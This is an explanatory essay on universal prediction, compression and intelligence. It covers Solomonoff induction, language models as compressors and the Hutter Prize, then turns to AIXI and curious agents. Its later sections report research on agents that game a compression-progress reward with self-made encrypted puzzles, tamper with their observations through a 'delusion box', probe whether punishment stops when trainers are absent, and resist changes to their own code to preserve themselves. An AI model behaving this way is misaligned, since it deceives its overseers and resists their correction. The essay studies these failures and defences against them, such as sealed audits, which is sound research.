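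Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the designer can draw programs from almost any computable distribution that gives each one some chance, and still get the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. In their programming language, a better distribution produced 137 times as many interesting programs. The prior still depends on the machine, but the designer can choose the machine by choosing the data.

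Their networks trained on about 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols, generated by programs that ran for at most 1,000 steps. The researchers could compare the networks only with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, which they calculated from those programs. Every network's loss was below this limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the limit is loose, so these results don't show how close any network came to Solomonoff's predictor.

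Simpler data allows an exact comparison with the best possible predictor. For sequences generated by random context trees, that predictor is context tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched it almost perfectly. Context tree weighting works at any length, but Transformers failed badly on sequences four times as long as those in training. Networks trained on program outputs also did better than chance at tasks such as reversing a string, though Transformers gained only a little accuracy from this training.

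### Pretraining as universal compression

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, extends this reasoning to ordinary language models and suggests that a large network could approximate the universal predictor. Their reasoning is that internet text records the results of many processes, including calculations, computer programs, chess games and legal arguments. A model that predicts all of it well has to approximate a mixture of those processes, and the more varied they are, the closer the mixture comes to a universal one. They expect the network's approximation to improve as models and their training grow.

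Researchers trained a Transformer to predict how Stockfish, a strong chess program, would evaluate positions from ten million games. The network then played strongly without searching ahead, mostly in positions that weren't in its training data. It had learned to approximate much of what Stockfish finds by searching, though it remained the weaker player.

The mathematical argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds it, and that new data come from sources the training data covered. Real models meet these conditions only roughly. Genewein and colleagues cite a study that tested large language models for a property that Bayesian predictors must have on data whose order doesn't matter, and found systematic violations. They answer that the theory describes only a perfectly trained model. That is true, but it means the theory alone can't predict how a real model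 will behave.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that even perfect training would produce the best predictor of the training data, not a universal predictor. It accepts that a network may learn algorithms during training, but denies that a falling loss shows convergence to Solomonoff's prior. No amount of human text includes the output of every program. The paper also cites a finding by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties.

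A model can also come close to the ideal predictor's expected loss and still fail badly in a particular environment, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows. Suppose the ideal predictor gives a certain opening sequence a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million, and in one environment that opening always occurs. Consider a copy of the predictor that is identical except that it treats the next 10,000 bits after that opening as coin tosses. The copy's expected loss is higher by at most 10,000 · 2^−20, or about 0.01 bits over the whole sequence, too little to notice in training. But in the environment with that opening, its predictions for those 10,000 bits are no better than chance.

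In general, if a predictor's expected loss is η bits above the ideal, its extra squared error in an environment with weight w can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. Averaged over all environments using the training weights, the extra error is only proportional to η. The predictor will therefore score well on benchmarks that resemble the training data, even if it does badly in rare environments. More encouragingly, Li and Teng also show that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the part of the error due to approximation grows at most in proportion to C. A developer can therefore limit the error on a rare but important kind of task by adding more examples of it to the training data.

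The argument gives a reason to expect pretraining on varied data to produce broad abilities, and experiments on small problems support it, but it doesn't establish how universal any existing model is. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues themselves call the theoretical case for the current approach "neither complete nor conclusive".

### The Hutter Prize and tufazip

In 2006, Hutter started a contest based on the link between compression and intelligence. Entrants compress a fixed extract from the English Wikipedia without losing any data, and the size of their software counts toward the total. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the reason: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." It argues that beating the record will probably require a smarter program.

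*The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) reports that the file was originally 100 megabytes and is now a gigabyte. Entrants may not use graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks run, and their time, memory and disk space are limited. They must shrink the record by at least 1%, and they win the same percentage of €500,000. The record stood at about 110 megabytes in April 2026, so the next winner had to save at least 1.1 megabytes, which would earn €5,000. By then, the prize had paid out €29,945 in eight awards.

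The Large Text Compression Benchmark, run by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, uses the same gigabyte and ranks entries by the size of the compressed text plus the zipped decoder. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes an entry that reduced the file to 105,388,353 bytes and ranked second on submission in September 2026. No other entry that relies entirely on a neural network for its predictions had done as well.

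Tufazip's network has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 326 megabytes, three times as much as the whole entry. The entry instead contains a smaller network that He trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. The program copies this network's two layers into twelve, which go on learning separately as it compresses the text. The decoder starts from the same small network and learns from the text it has already recovered, so at every point it has the same parameters as the encoder had and makes the same forecasts.

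The result works out at 0.84 bits per byte of text. Chinchilla managed 0.66, but only with 140 gigabytes of parameters that nobody counted.

### Why the record holders are not the most capable systems

Nobody would use tufazip to write software or plan an experiment, and no leading language model could win either contest. The main reason is that the file is too small. Built-in knowledge counts toward the compressed total, and in a gigabyte of text only a small amount of it can save more space than it takes up. The knowledge that makes a language model useful takes up many gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues found that every dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more to the total than they save, and that this size rises with the amount of data.

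The contest also rewards abilities in proportion to how often they help with this file. If skill at advanced mathematics made 1,000 passages easier to predict by 20 bits each, it would save 2,500 bytes, or about 0.002% of the record. The code for this skill would almost certainly be longer than that, so a sensible entrant would leave it out. A better way of handling Wikipedia's formatting could save far more. The rules allow this specialization, since Hutter Prize entries may fail on every other file.

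*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) draws a related distinction between structure in the world and structure in the way people represent it. Shorthand shortens a table of planetary positions just as it shortens a shopping list. A law of planetary motion also shortens the table, but unlike shorthand, it helps people predict where a planet will be. You can't tell from a file's size which kind of structure made it smaller.

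None of this refutes the theory, which concerns the shortest description of an agent's whole experience, but it weakens Hutter's case for the contest. Compressing a file further means finding more regularities in it, and those may or may not matter for other tasks.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how many bits per character 31 publicly available language models needed to encode recent web pages, Python code and mathematical papers, excluding the bits needed to store the models' parameters. They compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points, even though the models came from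 different companies and differed in size, design and training data.

This is good evidence that compression correlates with ability among such models, but weaker evidence that compression produces the ability, because a developer who uses more data and computation is likely to improve both. The correlation depends on what the models compress. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code.

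Some models did not fit the line. The DeepSeek-Coder models did better on two coding tests than their compression implied, perhaps because they had been trained on similar tasks. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics results after finding signs that their training data included test questions. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relationship found in ordinary language should hold for code, since code has strict rules and explicit abstractions.

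The study covers only base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. The most capable systems now receive further training, much of it by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Huang and colleagues excluded models with further training because these no longer predict arbitrary text. They also relied on the belief, common at the time, that such training adds little intelligence. They did cite early evidence, from one family of models, that a base model's compression predicts its mathematics scores after further training.

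Reinforcement learning could break the link between compression and intelligence. Suppose a base model gives the correct solution to a typical problem a probability of 0.3, and further training raises this to 0.9. The model's score triples, but it may be no better at predicting web pages, or even worse. It does compress correct solutions better, using about 0.15 bits per solution instead of 1.74. A defender of the compression view can therefore say that Huang's method would be measuring the wrong text. That preserves the principle, but choosing the right text requires already knowing which abilities count as intelligence.

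### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He summarizes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. An example is picking up an unfamiliar game after seeing it played a few times.

On this definition, a low loss is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it by training on more data. Suppose one learner reaches 0.8 bits per character after reading a billion words and another reaches the same figure after ten trillion. They compress new text equally well, so Huang's method would rate them the same. But the first needed a ten-thousandth of the experience, and would probably do better on a task for which little data exists. The same objection applies to any test that measures skill without accounting for the data used to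 acquire it, including the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used to measure intelligence.

The best reply from the compression side is to also count the bits used while the network is still learning. Greene explains the method, called prequential coding, which tufazip also uses. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it on each piece of data after it is sent. The total code length is the sum of the losses at every step, plus the length of the program. Early pieces take more bits because the network hasn't learned much yet, so a network that learns faster has a shorter total.

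Suppose two learners start at 8 bits per symbol and fall steadily to 1, one over a million symbols and the other over a hundred million. While learning, each uses an average of 3.5 bits per symbol more than its final rate, which adds 3.5 million bits for the first and 350 million for the second. Their final loss is identical, but their total code lengths on the same long text differ by 346.5 million bits. Judging compression by total code length therefore rewards much of what Chollet asks for, because prior knowledge adds to the length of the program and experience adds to the losses during learning.

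Compression can also speed up learning directly. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* considers a system that finds solutions by a search like Levin's, in which the time needed doubles with each extra bit of the solution's code. If a piece of code recurs in past solutions, the system can give it a short name. If this shortens the code for a new solution from 30 bits to 20, the search finds it about a thousand times faster. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies compression to Chollet's own test, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. It uses a neural network with no prior training on other data to approximate the best possible compressor.

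The reply works only if we count everything the learner started with. Tufazip's score includes its small starting network, but not the text He used to train that network or the configurations he tried on part of the same file before choosing one. And the method measures how quickly a system learns to predict a stream of data, whereas Chollet's definition is about learning new skills, which usually involve acting as well. A person who has read about swimming may predict the next paragraph of a swimming manual very well and still need many hours of practice to swim.

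## Whether an agent can cheat a reward for compression progress

Unlike entrants for the Hutter Prize, who can't choose the file they compress, Schmidhuber's curious agent chooses much of the data that it earns intrinsic reward for learning to compress. This reward is attractive because the agent earns it only for learning, so it soon gets none from noise or darkness. But an agent good enough at choosing its data might arrange for its compressor to improve whenever it likes.

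### The self-made puzzle

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit in 2009, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in the question session. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the transcript as *AI Alignment*. He told Schmidhuber that science does help an agent compress its observations, but that the agent would get the most reward by building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a version in which the device generates the key internally and the stream is highly regular before encryption.

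Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the agent has to store all million bits. Once the device reveals the key, the compressor can replace them with the key and a short decryption program, and the agent collects a reward of nearly a million bits. It has learned almost nothing except about the device, which can then start again with a new key. The device must keep each key secret at first, because the agent stores everything it observes and could otherwise compress the stream as it arrived.

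According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the talk live, reported claims about science, art and humour but none about morality. *Driven by Compression Progress* also makes a weaker claim than the one Arbital describes. It accepts that many cognitive systems exist to solve problems set from outside, and its controller turns to curiosity mainly when it knows no way to get more external reward. The objection is therefore strongest against an agent whose only goal is compression progress.

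Neither account of the exchange includes an answer from Schmidhuber. Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009, and Moshe Looks of Google analysed it in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). Looks thanks Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussion but attributes no reply to Schmidhuber.

### Whether the formula allows it

Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, which here includes both the encrypted stream and the key. The old compressor needs 1,000,256 bits. If the decryption program takes 5,000 bits, the new one needs about 5,256. The reward is the difference, about 995,000 bits, so the trick works under this formula.

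Adding up the rewards over the agent's life shows why the trick is so lucrative. The savings from each round of learning are measured on a longer history than the last, and the terms rearrange into

total reward = bits that new data cost on arrival − bits the whole history needs at the end.

The agent therefore gains most from data that take many bits to encode when they arrive but few bits later. If the compressor never uses more than one bit for each bit received, the total reward can't exceed the number of bits received, and the encrypting device gets close to that limit. A scientist would rarely do so well, because much of what she observes is either already predictable or permanently random. The encrypted stream also counts as interesting under the definition in *Driven by Compression Progress*.

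A better compressor could defeat the simplest version of the trick. After a few rounds, it might learn that each block of noise can be decrypted with the key that follows it. It could then shorten the next block as soon as the key was in the history, without further learning, so the reward would be zero. The agent could then build a device that also changes its encryption method each time. If a new method takes 5,000 bits to describe, the agent still keeps most of the reward for a million-bit block.

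One could also subtract from the agent's reward the bits that new data add to its history. Each puzzle would then produce a small net loss, but so would almost any other observation, so the agent would do best by staying in the dark room.

### What limited computation and storage change

The trick works only if the agent cannot find the key by itself. Looks shows that it fails if descriptions are scored only by length and the compressor can use any program that is certain to halt. A short program can then try every key until one fits, so the agent gains nothing when the device reveals the right one. If the score also includes the logarithm of the running time, trying all 2^256 keys adds about 256 bits, roughly as much as writing the key into the program. Revealing the key then saves at most an amount proportional to the logarithm of the key's length, and that logarithm is 8 for a 256-bit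 key.

A real compressor can't try every key, because at ten trillion keys a second that would take more than 10^56 years. Looks points out that the trick therefore works for the limited agents Schmidhuber had in mind.

A penalty for running time doesn't stop such an agent either. If decrypting the stream takes 100 times as many steps as copying it from storage, the logarithmic penalty rises by less than 7 bits, while the compression saves nearly a million. Storage and testing time do limit the agent, because each round adds another million bits to the history, but the same amount of data from a telescope would use just as much of both.

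### Signed progress on a sealed test

Another remedy is to stop scoring the agent on data it chose. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) scores it on a fixed test that it can't select, alter or inspect. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. The agent's reward for each update is its test loss (the average code length of the test data) before the update minus its test loss afterwards.

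For example, the loss might start at 5.0 and change over three updates:

| Update | Loss afterwards | Signed reward | Reward with losses ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The signed rewards add up to 5.0 − 3.9 = 1.1, the true improvement, because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once (a telescoping sum). However long the agent runs, its total reward can't grow unless its final test loss falls.

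Without the negative reward, the agent could go back and forth between 4.2 and 4.6, forgetting something and earning 0.4 each time it relearned it. A hundred rounds would yield 40 with no improvement. When Mittal and Gupta made a model alternate in this way, its test performance ended 0.07 worse on average, but the rewards added up to 1.42 when losses were ignored. *Driven by Compression Progress* describes the reward in words as something the agent receives whenever it saves bits. Its formula also gives a negative reward when compression gets worse, but an engineer who followed only the verbal description could leave this out.

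The encrypting device earns nothing under this scheme, unless knowing its keys happens to help with the test.

A real test contains a limited number of examples, so the measured loss differs from the true one. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. The sum depends only on the first and last losses, each of which can be wrong by at most Δ, so

total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

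The number of updates doesn't appear in this bound. If the agent can reach only N models, and losses lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R · √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of test examples. With 1,000 models, losses up to 4.6 and a 5% risk of failure, 512 examples allow an excess reward of about 0.94. A hundred times as many examples reduce it to about 0.09. For a large neural network, the number of reachable models can be so great that the bound is useless.

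Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 examples. Its measured progress was 2.39, but its performance on fresh examples got worse by 1.50. Cheating was possible even when the test examples were hidden. An attacker that could request 8,000 scores from a 200-example test raised its measured progress 3.24 above its true progress, though the calculated limit was 1.64. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a Δ that covers every model the attacker can reach. Rounding the scores, or releasing a score only once, stopped the attack.

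The main experiment used generated puzzles in the style of Chollet's visual test. A scheduler chose which of 32 families of puzzles a model should train on next, and 8 of the families were pure noise. The scheduler spent 50% of the training on noise when rewarded for prediction error, and 22% when rewarded for progress on the sealed test. Random choice would spend 25%, so rewarding progress on the sealed test was only slightly better than chance at avoiding noise. The model's accuracy with that reward was 38.7%, compared with 37.6% for random choice and 39.1% for a scheduler given the identities of the noise families. The paper describes the lead in accuracy as narrow.

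There is a stronger case against letting the agent select the data used to measure its progress. Mittal and Gupta measured about 40 times as much progress on data the agent had selected as on the sealed test.

This protection removes much of what made curiosity attractive. Someone has to decide in advance what the test contains, and an agent that discovers a regularity nobody thought to include gets no reward for it. If learning that regularity makes the model slightly worse on the test, the agent loses reward. The total reward is also limited, because the loss can't fall below the level set by the randomness in the test data. By contrast, Schmidhuber's agent can keep finding new things to learn for as long as its surroundings provide them. Mittal and Gupta note that their guarantee doesn't show that the test covers everything a developer cares about.

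### When maximizing the reward means exploring

An agent rewarded only for real improvements could still fail to learn what matters about its surroundings. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what an agent would learn if it maximized its reward perfectly.

They judge a policy by the record it produces. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone could use A's record to imitate the record B would have produced in the same world. This person may toss coins and wait for a longer record from A, but doesn't know which world it came from. In every possible world, the imitation must match the probabilities of B's records to any desired accuracy. A explores strictly better if B's record can't also be used to imitate A's.

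The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or play, which keeps the display showing random digits and colours. Either way, the agent hears the alarm if it rings. An agent that inspects can imitate the record it would have got by playing, because it can copy what it heard and make up the display's output with coin tosses. An agent that plays can't supply the answer from the inspection, because after any period of silence the alarm may still ring. In the worst case, its best guess is wrong half the time.

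Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded for surprising observations always plays, however much weight it gives to future rewards. An agent rewarded for information gain about which world it is in inspects if it discounts future rewards. More generally, if there are finitely many possible worlds and each has some prior probability, a policy that explores strictly better always has higher total undiscounted information gain.

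Similar rewards can favour learning less. In another example, an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities, it gets 1.875 for learning all four and 3 for learning only three. The information gain is 4 bits for learning all four and 3 bits for learning three.

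The example for compression progress is a machine with two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit that distinguishes two possible worlds, and the other reveals the result of a coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses first, every later observation repeats what that press revealed. The ideal compressor always finds the shortest combined description of a model and the record given that model. But its language, starting model and background knowledge are fixed before anyone decides which button does what.

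In both cases the record consists of a random bit repeated forever, along with the agent's actions, so each policy has the same expected reward whichever way the buttons are wired. An optimal policy that presses the left button first is therefore still optimal if the right button is the informative one. But an agent following it can never do better than chance at guessing from its record which world it is in, while pressing the right button would reveal this at once. By the theorem, for every such compressor, at least one of the two wirings has an optimal policy that fails in this way.

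Viteri and colleagues note limits to this result. Other optimal policies may press the informative button, and there may be no single wiring that defeats every compressor. They also leave open what happens if the compressor is given the set of possible worlds, including what each button does, as information gain is in their comparison. The agent that presses the wrong button still learns a bit that determines everything it sees from then on. It takes outside knowledge to tell that this bit is an accident and the other is a property of the world.

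In another of their constructions, which uses a specially designed description language, every policy on the two-button machine earns an infinite total reward, though there is only one bit to discover. The best model of the record is always a copy of the record, so the compressor replaces its model at each step and saves at least one bit every time. This can't happen on a fixed test, where the savings add up to the difference between the first and last compressed lengths.

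### Whether the progress is worth having

By the standard of honesty, the encrypting device doesn't cheat Schmidhuber's formula, because the agent does end up with a shorter description of its history. The agent may even be exploring, since the keys are unknown facts about its surroundings. In a warehouse full of such devices, it would have to open them all to learn everything there, though what it learned would be of no use to anyone.

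Looks proposes giving compression progress more weight when the data matter more. Progress on pictures of faces or the contents of books would count, but progress on encrypted 1s would not. He thinks people already weight their curiosity this way, which is why they find faces so interesting. Looks concedes that the result is less elegant than Schmidhuber's principle. His proposal also requires a judgement about what is worth knowing, which a general measure of progress was supposed to make unnecessary.

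The weights would have to be chosen carefully. Arbital warns that ruling out one unwanted way to maximize a goal often leaves a similar one available. For example, an agent rewarded for progress on faces could build a device that encrypts photographs of faces.

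## Whether AIXI can improve itself

Schmidhuber's curious agent earns reward when training improves its compressor, but AIXI has nothing comparable to train. Its forecasts get better as data arrive because each observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. But the rule for weighting the programs and the rule for choosing an action never change. Self-improvement would mean changing one of those rules, so AIXI learns without improving itself.

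### Why the ideal agent has nothing to rewrite

Suppose AIXI could replace its own code at any time. It would never expect to gain by doing so, for the following reasons:

1. A policy picks an action for every possible history, so it can include any later change of behaviour. An agent that follows one rule for 1,000 steps and then installs another is following a single, longer rule.
2. No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's under AIXI's own prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. It covers every policy that contains a rewrite.
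3. The same holds at every later step. Whatever AIXI has observed, its remaining actions are the best ones given the updated weights, so a rewrite never starts to look better.
4. A rewrite could still save time, memory or electricity, but AIXI's definition puts no cost on any of them.

In the earlier example of two levers, trying R first earned 59.6 on average over 100 steps, and no policy does better. An agent that always pulls L would earn 50. If it pulled L for 20 steps and then rewrote itself to try R first, it would earn 57.6, which is 7.6 more. AIXI uses the better rule from the start, so it would gain nothing from this rewrite.

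An agent with limited computation, however, can gain from improving its own code. Suppose an agent takes ten seconds over each decision and earns 1 point per decision, or 8,640 points a day. Code that made the same decisions in half the time would double its earnings. AIXI's decisions take no time, so faster code would not help it. This is why self-improvement has a role in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, where every step of computation uses up part of the machine's lifetime, but not in AIXI.

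The argument doesn't show that AIXI's rules are the best by anyone else's standard. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI would get more reward if somebody replaced its code with Thompson sampling, but it would expect the replacement to be disastrous.

It also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to the code that produces them. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes an environment that can read the agent's code. For any agent, one such environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. An agent there would get more reward by becoming a different agent, however much computing power it had. AIXI's definition excludes such cases because it places the agent outside its environment.

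### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this arrangement with a man called Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, so he has to consider every possible one. But he never has to think about himself, and nothing in the game can change his brain.

AIXI is likewise separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter call it a dualist, after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Its actions depend on what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

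More data can't correct this, because AIXI's mixture includes only computable environments and AIXI itself is incomputable. A program that described a world containing a working AIXI would have to compute AIXI's actions, so the mixture has no such program. For the same reason, AIXI can't fully represent another AIXI. The computable version, AIXItl, has a similar problem, because it runs for far longer than any program it examines.

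AIXI can still learn a lot about its body. If a fault makes the left arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the right, AIXI can discover this, because a body with that fault is just another computable environment. It can also discover that a new camera gives sharper pictures, and install one. But it can't represent a change to the process that makes its choices. The equation takes a maximum at every future step, so AIXI always plans as if it will choose the best action at that step, with its memory intact, whatever has happened to the computer it runs on.

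### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that this would eventually lead both AIXI and AIXItl to crush their own hardware with an anvil "just to see what happens". AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward, but it can easily expect that from dropping the anvil.

Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It gives a probability of 1% to worlds where smashing its casing would double its reward from then on. In all its other hypotheses, the experiment costs one step's reward and changes nothing else. Leaving the anvil alone is worth 500, and dropping it is worth

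0.99 · 0.5 · 999 + 0.01 · 1 · 999 ≈ 504.5.

AIXI drops the anvil. An agent that knew the blow would destroy it would value the experiment at zero.

The usual reply is that AIXI could learn to avoid such acts, as children do. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) presents this argument through an imaginary defender of AIXI, who takes up Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and control its rewards. The trainer would lower the reward a little as AIXI lifts the anvil, and a little more as the anvil nears the casing. Engineers could also interfere with the hardware in ways just short of dangerous, such as holding a magnet to a fuse to slow one arm. The defender argues that a system that generalizes as well as AIXI should soon recognize other threats.

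Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish, which may differ from what is deadly. If it expected them to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it would have no reason to avoid that danger. Small punishments also can't outweigh the chance that an experiment brings a large reward. To deter AIXI from every such experiment, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward it could earn up to its horizon. AIXI might also notice that punishments come from trainers pressing a button, and test what happens when nobody is there to press it.

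These objections show that training is unreliable, not that it must fail. One reader pointed out that his own children would have died or been maimed by now without supervision. Another imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places and sharing their data. Whenever a machine was destroyed, AIXI would lose its view and control of that place, and it could learn from this to protect the rest. Bensinger conceded that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, his criticism is "very wrong".

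A different repair changes how AIXI interprets its past. Suppose engineers interfere with the hardware so that it moves left when AIXI has chosen right. The history records a move to the left, and AIXI as usually defined treats this as its own choice, so it learns nothing about the interference. A modified AIXI could work out what it would have chosen at each past step and compare this with what the hardware did. It could then learn that tampering with the computer stops its choices from taking effect, and infer that crushing the computer might stop them permanently. *Anvil Problem* mentions that a redefinition like this may solve the problem in practice. The agent would still not believe that its choices depend on the computer, only that the computer can prevent them from taking effect.

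Training is less helpful for upgrades. A trainer could reward AIXI for installing a faster processor, but AIXI would then be learning which installations people reward. *The Problem with AIXI* makes this point about AIXItl, which could benefit from a better computer but cannot represent that it would think better afterwards. *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code and notes that the result is no longer AIXItl. A commenter replied that it would at least be AIXItl for the first step. But it would start without a good model of self-modification, so it would very probably replace itself with a program that does nothing useful.

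### Histories that end

AIXI would avoid the anvil if it expected its observations and rewards to stop. Bensinger doubts that it would expect this, because a program that prints AIXI's history and stops after the crash needs extra bits to encode the stop, which makes it more complex than one that prints the same history and continues.

How much this matters depends on the number of extra bits. In the example above, AIXI leaves the anvil alone if it gives a probability of more than about 0.9% to losing all later reward. If the programs that stop need six extra bits, their probability is about 1.5% and AIXI leaves the anvil alone, but with seven extra bits it is about 0.8% and AIXI drops the anvil. The choice of universal machine can easily change the number of extra bits by one.

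AIXI's mixture contains programs that stop producing observations. If the programs that fit the history have a total weight of 0.004, and those of them that will produce another observation have a weight of 0.003, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to only 75%. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 25% as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

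On this interpretation, death is equivalent to entering a state in which every later reward is zero. Dying is therefore never better than living if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but never worse if they lie between −1 and 0, in which case the agent becomes suicidal. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first range into the second, yet it would make no difference to the choices of an agent that couldn't die.

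Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability has much to do with death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program may fail to print its next observation because it is stuck in an endless calculation, which is no evidence that AIXI is about to be destroyed. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. Some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so anything might happen next, and a cautious agent could assume the worst.

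Their example of a perilous environment has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^−t. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

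so the agent plays safe.

If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst that can follow is the lowest possible reward at every later step. In this environment the lowest reward is 1, which adds another 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the worst continuation would add nothing and the two interpretations would agree.

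The question is harder to avoid when an agent pursues something other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any utility function that satisfies a continuity condition, and prove that an optimal policy then exists. If the missing probability means death, the designer must also specify how good each history is if it ends there. They add that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

### Agents whose code the world can change

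Mark Ring, who worked at Schmidhuber's institute IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau studied agents modeled on AIXI in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The agents' code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. The agents also have a "delusion box", a device that lets them alter their observations before receiving them.

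An agent that maximizes reward will set the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 0.5. An agent rewarded for correct predictions also uses the box, to give itself a sequence it can predict. An agent that seeks knowledge, much like Schmidhuber's curious agents, doesn't consistently use the box, because it can learn more from the real environment.

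With the box set to 1, the reward-maximizing agent has nothing more to gain. It can lose only if something changes its code, since the new program might not keep the box set. Ring and Orseau conclude that it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive, which they define as keeping its original code. Such an agent would resist an upgrade to its code as firmly as damage to it. They present these results as arguments, not theorems, and the survival result covers a simplified case in which the only alternative program always does the same thing.

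Whether an agent would keep its goals depends on how it values a future in which they have changed. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each parcel it sorts and can sort 100 a day. It could rewrite its goal so that it gets 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. If it scores the future by the goal it will have then, it makes the change. If it scores the future by its present goal, as a Gödel machine does, and foresees that it would stop sorting, it expects 0 points a day after the change instead of 100, so it keeps the goal.

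An agent could also judge outcomes by its present goal but assume that it will keep choosing the best actions for that goal, however it changes its code. AIXI's equation contains this assumption. The agent would then be indifferent between keeping the goal and changing it, and might change it by accident.

In their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring first define an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step it outputs an action and the program it will run next, within fixed limits on time and memory. The best such agent must choose good successor programs as well as good actions, so self-improvement becomes part of its task.

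They then remove the outside computer. As Orseau put it in an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), any intelligent program we write will be part of the world, and the world will compute it. The best initial program is the one that maximizes V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

Here π₁ is the program the designer installs, πₜ is whatever the same part of the computer's memory contains at step t, and ρ is the probability of those contents given the earlier ones. The utility function u assigns a value to the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t.

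This equation has a single maximum, over the programs the designer could install, whereas AIXI's has one at every step. Once the program is installed, the world's laws determine everything, including what the agent decides. Only the world limits the agent's later size and computing time. In one illustration, the agent is a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program would have to learn to avoid them.

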